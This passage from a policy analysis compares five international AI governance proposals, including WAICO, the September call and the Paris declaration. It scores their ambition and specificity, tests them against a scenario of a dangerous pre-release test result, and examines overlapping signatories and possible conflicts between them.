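Companies can also stay out of a market or release a weaker product there. In 2024, Meta withheld an advanced version of its Llama model from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. European businesses lost access to that model, while Meta continued to develop it. Companies know that as AI becomes more useful, countries will have more to lose by threatening to exclude the best models.

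The comparison with medicines no longer holds if the American government intervenes. India lets American inspectors visit its drug factories because it wants the exports. The United States could forbid its AI companies from showing unreleased models to foreign inspectors on national security grounds. Companies would then be unable to admit inspectors, even if they were willing to do so to win European customers.

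The shipping dispute shows that the Trump administration is willing to obstruct international rules as well as stay out of them. In his September speech, Trump also urged members of the International Criminal Court, which the United States never joined, to leave it. Governments that back an AI body will probably face similar pressure, and most of them rely on American chips, cloud services or military protection.

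The history of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to both views. Ireland began campaigning for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the treaty took effect in 1970 without France or China, which joined only in 1992. But the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it. Smaller states put the subject on the agenda, and the treaty became possible when the two leading nuclear powers decided that it served their interests.

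Countries could reasonably start with standards for released models, since they can enforce those themselves. They could also agree on methods for inspecting unreleased models and test them on developers that volunteer or work on their territory, so that the methods would be available if American policy changed. Until then, the body could tell governments much more about the models on sale in their countries than about those American companies were still developing.

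## How the proposals compare in ambition and specificity

Of the five main texts, the September call proposes the strongest powers for an international body, and the WAICO agreement settles the most practical details. None of them gives an international body the power to delay the release of a dangerous model.

The table scores each text on ambition (five steps, from closer cooperation between existing bodies to a power to restrict development) and on specificity (how many of six practical questions it answers). The Paris declaration, Guterres's request and the Bridgetown call do not propose a body, so the six questions apply to whatever arrangement their sponsors want instead.

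| Text | Operative verb | Legal form | Tasks | Members | Trigger | Date | Funding | Ambition (1–5) | Specificity (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO agreement | "Establish" | Treaty organisation | Training, matching supply and demand, coordinating rules and standards | Any state | None | On the third ratification | Annual contributions, plus gifts the Council approves | 2 | 5 |
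| September call | "Explore creating" | Not stated | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Not stated | A model crosses a capability threshold | Not stated | Not stated | 4 | 2 |
| Paris declaration | "Commit" to cooperate; "exploring whether" a mechanism would help | Not stated | Common tests, published results, incident reports | Not stated | Serious incidents and early signs of harm | Not stated | Not stated | 1 | 2 |
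| Guterres's framework | "Develop", or "begin discussions" | Neither a treaty nor regulation | Shared safety measures, tests, standards and oversight | All UN member states | None | Within a year | Not stated | 1 | 4 |
| Bridgetown call | Invest | Not stated | Build AI capacity in the Global South | Not stated | None | Not stated | Governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations | 1 | 2 |

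Proposals for institutions with stronger powers are worded more tentatively. WAICO's founders "establish" a body that has no power to carry out checks, while the leaders behind the September call only want governments to "explore" one that could do so.

### Reasons for the scores

WAICO is on step 2 because its members would discuss and coordinate their rules, with no known procedure for adopting a common standard. Step 3 is also defensible, since members are to coordinate technical standards and Magliveras thinks the organisation could issue binding principles without another treaty. The agreement sets no calendar date, but its rule for when it takes effect counts as an answer on timing. It leaves only the trigger open, and an organisation that mainly helps countries adopt AI has little need for one.

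The September call is on step 4 because of the phrase "enable verification". If that means only that the institution would publish methods for national institutes to use, the call belongs on step 3. A reader who gave more weight to "explore" could place it on step 2, because the leaders have so far asked only for a discussion. The score here is for the powers they named, not how likely anyone is to grant them. The call gets a point for its trigger, although nobody has defined a threshold. It gets none for membership, because the President of the Republic of Finland's published text asks UN members to explore the institution without saying that all of them could join it.

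The Paris signatories would work through national authorities and existing networks, which is step 1. Their possible "cooperation mechanism" would be on step 2 if it became a regular forum. They answer two questions about their cooperation as a whole, what it would do and what would trigger it, but none about the mechanism itself. The ladder measures only international power, so it undervalues this text by leaving out the developers' promise to build shutdown mechanisms.

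Guterres's framework is the hardest to place. It gets step 1 because he has not asked for an international oversight body, and his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, expects countries to use the framework to build their own national systems. Guterres does ask for independent oversight of advanced models, which would put the framework on step 4 if an international body did the overseeing. Its specificity score would fall from four to two without the answer on legal form, which comes from Gill, and the one-year deadline, which is missing from Guterres's closing request as allAfrica quotes it.

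The Bridgetown call arguably falls below even step 1, because investment in AI capacity gives nobody any power over a state or company. Some of the summit's participants also wanted support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but Xinhua reports this separately from the contents of the call. If the two were treated as one document, it could rank as high as the September call, on step 4. The tasks and the source of money are clear in outline, but no government has promised an amount.

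### Whether ambition and specificity go together

The scores show no clear relationship between ambition and specificity. Treating the steps as ordinary numbers gives a correlation of about −0.1, which changes to about +0.2 if Guterres's framework moves from step 1 to step 4. Neither figure means much, because there are only five texts and the scores are so open to dispute.

Each proposal's stage explains its specificity better. WAICO's founders had a year to write a treaty, and a treaty needs rules on membership, voting and money before anyone can sign it. Norway and Finland had about a week to collect signatures for a one-page appeal. The resolution that created the UN's scientific panel fits this pattern. Diplomats spent eleven months on it, and it has the same scores as the WAICO agreement (step 2 and five answers).

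An institution's proposed powers probably also affect how specific a proposal is, because governments can settle details more easily when little depends on them. A government can accept almost any voting rule in an organisation that cannot inspect it. States that might have inspectors in their data centres would argue over the terms, including who appoints the inspectors and who sees their findings.

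A strong and detailed text is still possible. The IAEA's statute, which states approved in 1956, combined a right to inspect with a board, a budget and rules on membership. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped negotiate it, whereas the September call has no comparable backing from the two leading AI powers.

#### Could the September call borrow WAICO's details?

Several of WAICO's rules would work badly in a body that verifies.

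The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, which suits an organisation for training and cooperation because it can start small. An inspectorate could not do its job if its only three members hosted no frontier developers. The founders of a verification body would more likely want specific countries to ratify before it began, as the nuclear test ban treaty requires of 44 named states. Several of those states have not ratified that treaty, which has kept it out of force for three decades. A compromise would be to start with standards among willing states and begin inspections only once the governments that host the main developers had joined.

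WAICO also lets any state join without accepting a safety commitment. A verification body would have to require its members at least to declare large models and admit inspectors. Otherwise a state could vote on other countries' inspections while refusing its own.

WAICO's voting rules would be another problem, because 18 of its 38 members could pass a decision if only the minimum number attended. Governments might accept that for a training programme, but they would be unlikely to accept it for a finding that one of them had broken its commitments. At the IAEA, a smaller board makes such findings, and the countries most advanced in nuclear technology always have seats on it.

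WAICO's funding rules would be easier to adapt. Contributions based on ability to pay could fund an inspectorate, but the WAICO Council may also accept gifts from companies. A body that inspects AI companies should take money from them only through compulsory fees, so that a company cannot stop paying after a bad result.

The opposite approach, adding verification to WAICO, would keep an existing treaty but have these same weaknesses. It would also require amending the treaty, and European and North American governments would have to join an organisation in Shanghai that they did not help design.

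### A dangerous test result two weeks before release

Suppose that two weeks before a new model's release, the developer's own tests show that it can break into well-defended networks with little human help. This crosses the developer's threshold for dangerous cyber ability. The table shows what would happen under each proposal if governments and companies had already carried it out in full.

| Text | Who must be told? | Who checks the result? | Who meets? | Who can delay the release? |
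|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO agreement | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| September call | Unclear, because a test result may not count as an incident | Independent evaluators with "sufficient access" | States, through the new institution | No answer |
| Paris declaration | Possibly governments and other developers, with no firm duty | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | No answer | The developer, or a national authority if its law allows |
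| Guterres's framework | No answer yet | Independent evaluators whom nobody has named | No answer | No answer |
| Bridgetown call | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The September call asks governments to share reports of "serious safety incidents". The break-in at Hugging Face in July was clearly one, but a worrying test score might not be, since it has harmed nobody. The Paris signatories cover this case better because they also want to share "material precursor signals of serious harm" (Government.nl copy), but they only "recognize the value" of doing so. Developers firmly promised to disclose known risks, but with no deadline or named recipient, so a company could keep that promise by publishing a worrying result on the day of release.

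Two weeks is very little time for an outside evaluation. Evaluators might manage one if they already had a contract, security clearance and computing power, but not if they had to arrange these during the two weeks. A useful rule would require developers to give evaluators the model a minimum number of weeks before release, but none of the five texts includes such a requirement.

Only the September call provides for a meeting. An institution with a duty officer and a list of contacts could arrange a video call within a day or two. Deciding what to tell the participants would be harder, because some governments would want to use a model that had crossed the threshold in their own cyberattacks, and the developer would still have it. The institution could tell all members about the crossing but give the technical details only to those responsible for protecting networks.

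After the meeting, the states could ask the developer to delay release, but the developer could refuse. The September call would make testing mandatory, but it would not make release depend on passing the tests. The Paris signatories come closer to such a condition, since developers commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. If an authority had a standard that ruled out releasing such a model, it could enforce that standard under its own law; otherwise, the developer would decide.

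The answers also depend on who the developer is:

- *Mistral AI.* The company and the French government both signed in Paris, and France has also joined the September call. The European Commission could restrict the model in the EU under the AI Act, without relying on any of the five texts.
- *OpenAI or Anthropic.* Both companies signed in Paris but the American government did not, and no general federal law makes them test frontier models before release.
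- *Google DeepMind.* In Britain the position is reversed. The government signed the Paris declaration, Google did not, and Britain has no general AI law to fill the gap.
- *A Chinese developer.* China has joined WAICO, which places no duties on companies. Any order to wait would have to come from China's own regulators.

The first case is the only one in which both the company and its government have made international promises about the model, and even there the power to delay the release comes from EU law.

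### Which states have signed more than one text

*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gives the clearest list of WAICO signatories, with all 37 states that had signed by August, including Cambodia, Myanmar and Zambia. It was published by SESEC, a European project that follows technical standardisation in China.

Three of the 37 also signed the September call at its launch: Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa.

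The September call and the Paris declaration share more signatories. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain signed the Paris declaration but did not sign the September call at its launch.

None of the nine states on the first full Paris list had signed the WAICO agreement by August, so no state is known to have signed all three. The real overlaps may be larger because China has not named WAICO's 38th signatory, the September call had grown to 32 states by 20 November, and Emmanuel Macron's figure of 18 heads of state and government for the Paris declaration is twice the number on that list.

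The United States is the only leading AI power known to have rejected all three proposals. China has signed only the WAICO agreement. India and South Korea, which both have large AI industries, are not on the WAICO list, the launch list for the September call or the first Paris lists, though either could have signed later.

By late November, at most 67 states, about a third of the UN's members, had signed the WAICO agreement or the September call, the two texts that involve an institution. The two groups of signatories are similar in size, but only the September call's supporters include several wealthy countries with testing institutes and large markets.

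Signing both texts gives Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa little power over the frontier developers. But they could carry proposals between the two groups, and they have a practical reason to, because they would be worse off if the groups adopted incompatible rules.

### Whether the proposals compete

#### Signs that they could work together

Sponsors mostly treat the newer texts as parts of one effort. In the version of their text that the Élysée published, the Paris signatories name the September call among the efforts that prepared the ground for it. A Finnish minister drew a similar link between the call and the Bridgetown summit.

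Britain and Norway have gone a little further. Their AI and digital ministers signed a joint statement in Oslo on 12 November. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commits them to explore "more complementary and interoperable international AI governance" and to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce cooperation in international forums. Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart AI Norway would also share good practice on testing.

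The ministers' statement could connect the September call, which Norway co-wrote, with the plan for a G20 agreement that Andy Burnham announced later that month. The statement does not name either initiative and creates no legal obligations. International governance is only one of its topics, alongside computing infrastructure and military AI. Still, it shows that Britain does not see its own plan as an alternative that Norway must oppose.

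The texts would also fill some of each other's gaps. The institution in the September call could host the repository of tests and results that the Paris signatories want, and use those tests as a first draft of its standards. Guterres's framework could then give this arrangement a mandate from the whole UN membership, and WAICO and the investors addressed in the Bridgetown call could pay for training.

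Governments could do this without merging the texts. A small office could run the repository long before states agreed on inspections, and WAICO could train officials to use its tests without having any say in the results.

#### Where they could conflict

WAICO, the only new treaty organisation, fits least easily into this arrangement. Neither the September call nor the Paris declaration mentions it, although the Paris signatories credit the G7, the Seoul summit and the Security Council meeting, among others.

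Magliveras thinks some governments will never want to join WAICO, partly because they already have their own binding rules, such as the EU's AI Act. This explanation is not very convincing. Eight EU states and the European Commission signed the September call at its launch, so having their own law has not turned them against an international institution. WAICO's lack of safety powers and distrust of China seem more likely reasons.

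He also argues that the UN should have been AI's global regulator, and that newcomers will try to take over that role while the UN fails to act. If he is right, Guterres's framework and WAICO are competing for the role. Guterres has not treated WAICO as a competitor, since he attended the signing in Shanghai, and WAICO's agreement calls for convergence with the UN's work.

Technical standards are the most likely source of conflict. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will shape the rules together or in practice adopt Chinese-led standards. Most members have limited technical capabilities, so they would struggle to propose alternatives.

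Kenya could be the first country affected, because it has signed the WAICO agreement and also belongs to the network of testing institutes that the Paris signatories want to use. If the two groups recommended different tests for the same danger, Kenyan officials would have to choose between them or pay for both. A Chinese model might then pass in one system and an American model in the other, with no way to compare them.

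Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on test methods in a forum that both groups already attend. China, the United States and many European countries take part in the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations. Its standards are voluntary and often take years to develop, which is a serious drawback for frontier models. A short common method for measuring one danger, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, would be a more realistic first project than a complete set of rules.

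The Paris declaration competes with the September call because a government that wants to be seen acting on AI can sign the weaker Paris text instead. Britain and Japan may have done this, although both could also have had honest doubts about a new institution. No state has publicly withdrawn from the September call in favour of the Paris approach.

#### What a combined proposal would still lack

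Even if every sponsor cooperated, the group would not include the United States. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs the support of both the United States and China.

This is a good argument for using the G20, but a weaker one for expecting it to create a new body, because all its members endorsed principles against new AI regulators in September. To keep the two leading powers involved, Britain would probably have to leave out the institution that Norway and Finland want governments to explore. Burnham could instead seek common tests and incident reports in the G20 while Norway and Finland develop the institution with other states, so that an American refusal would not stop both efforts.
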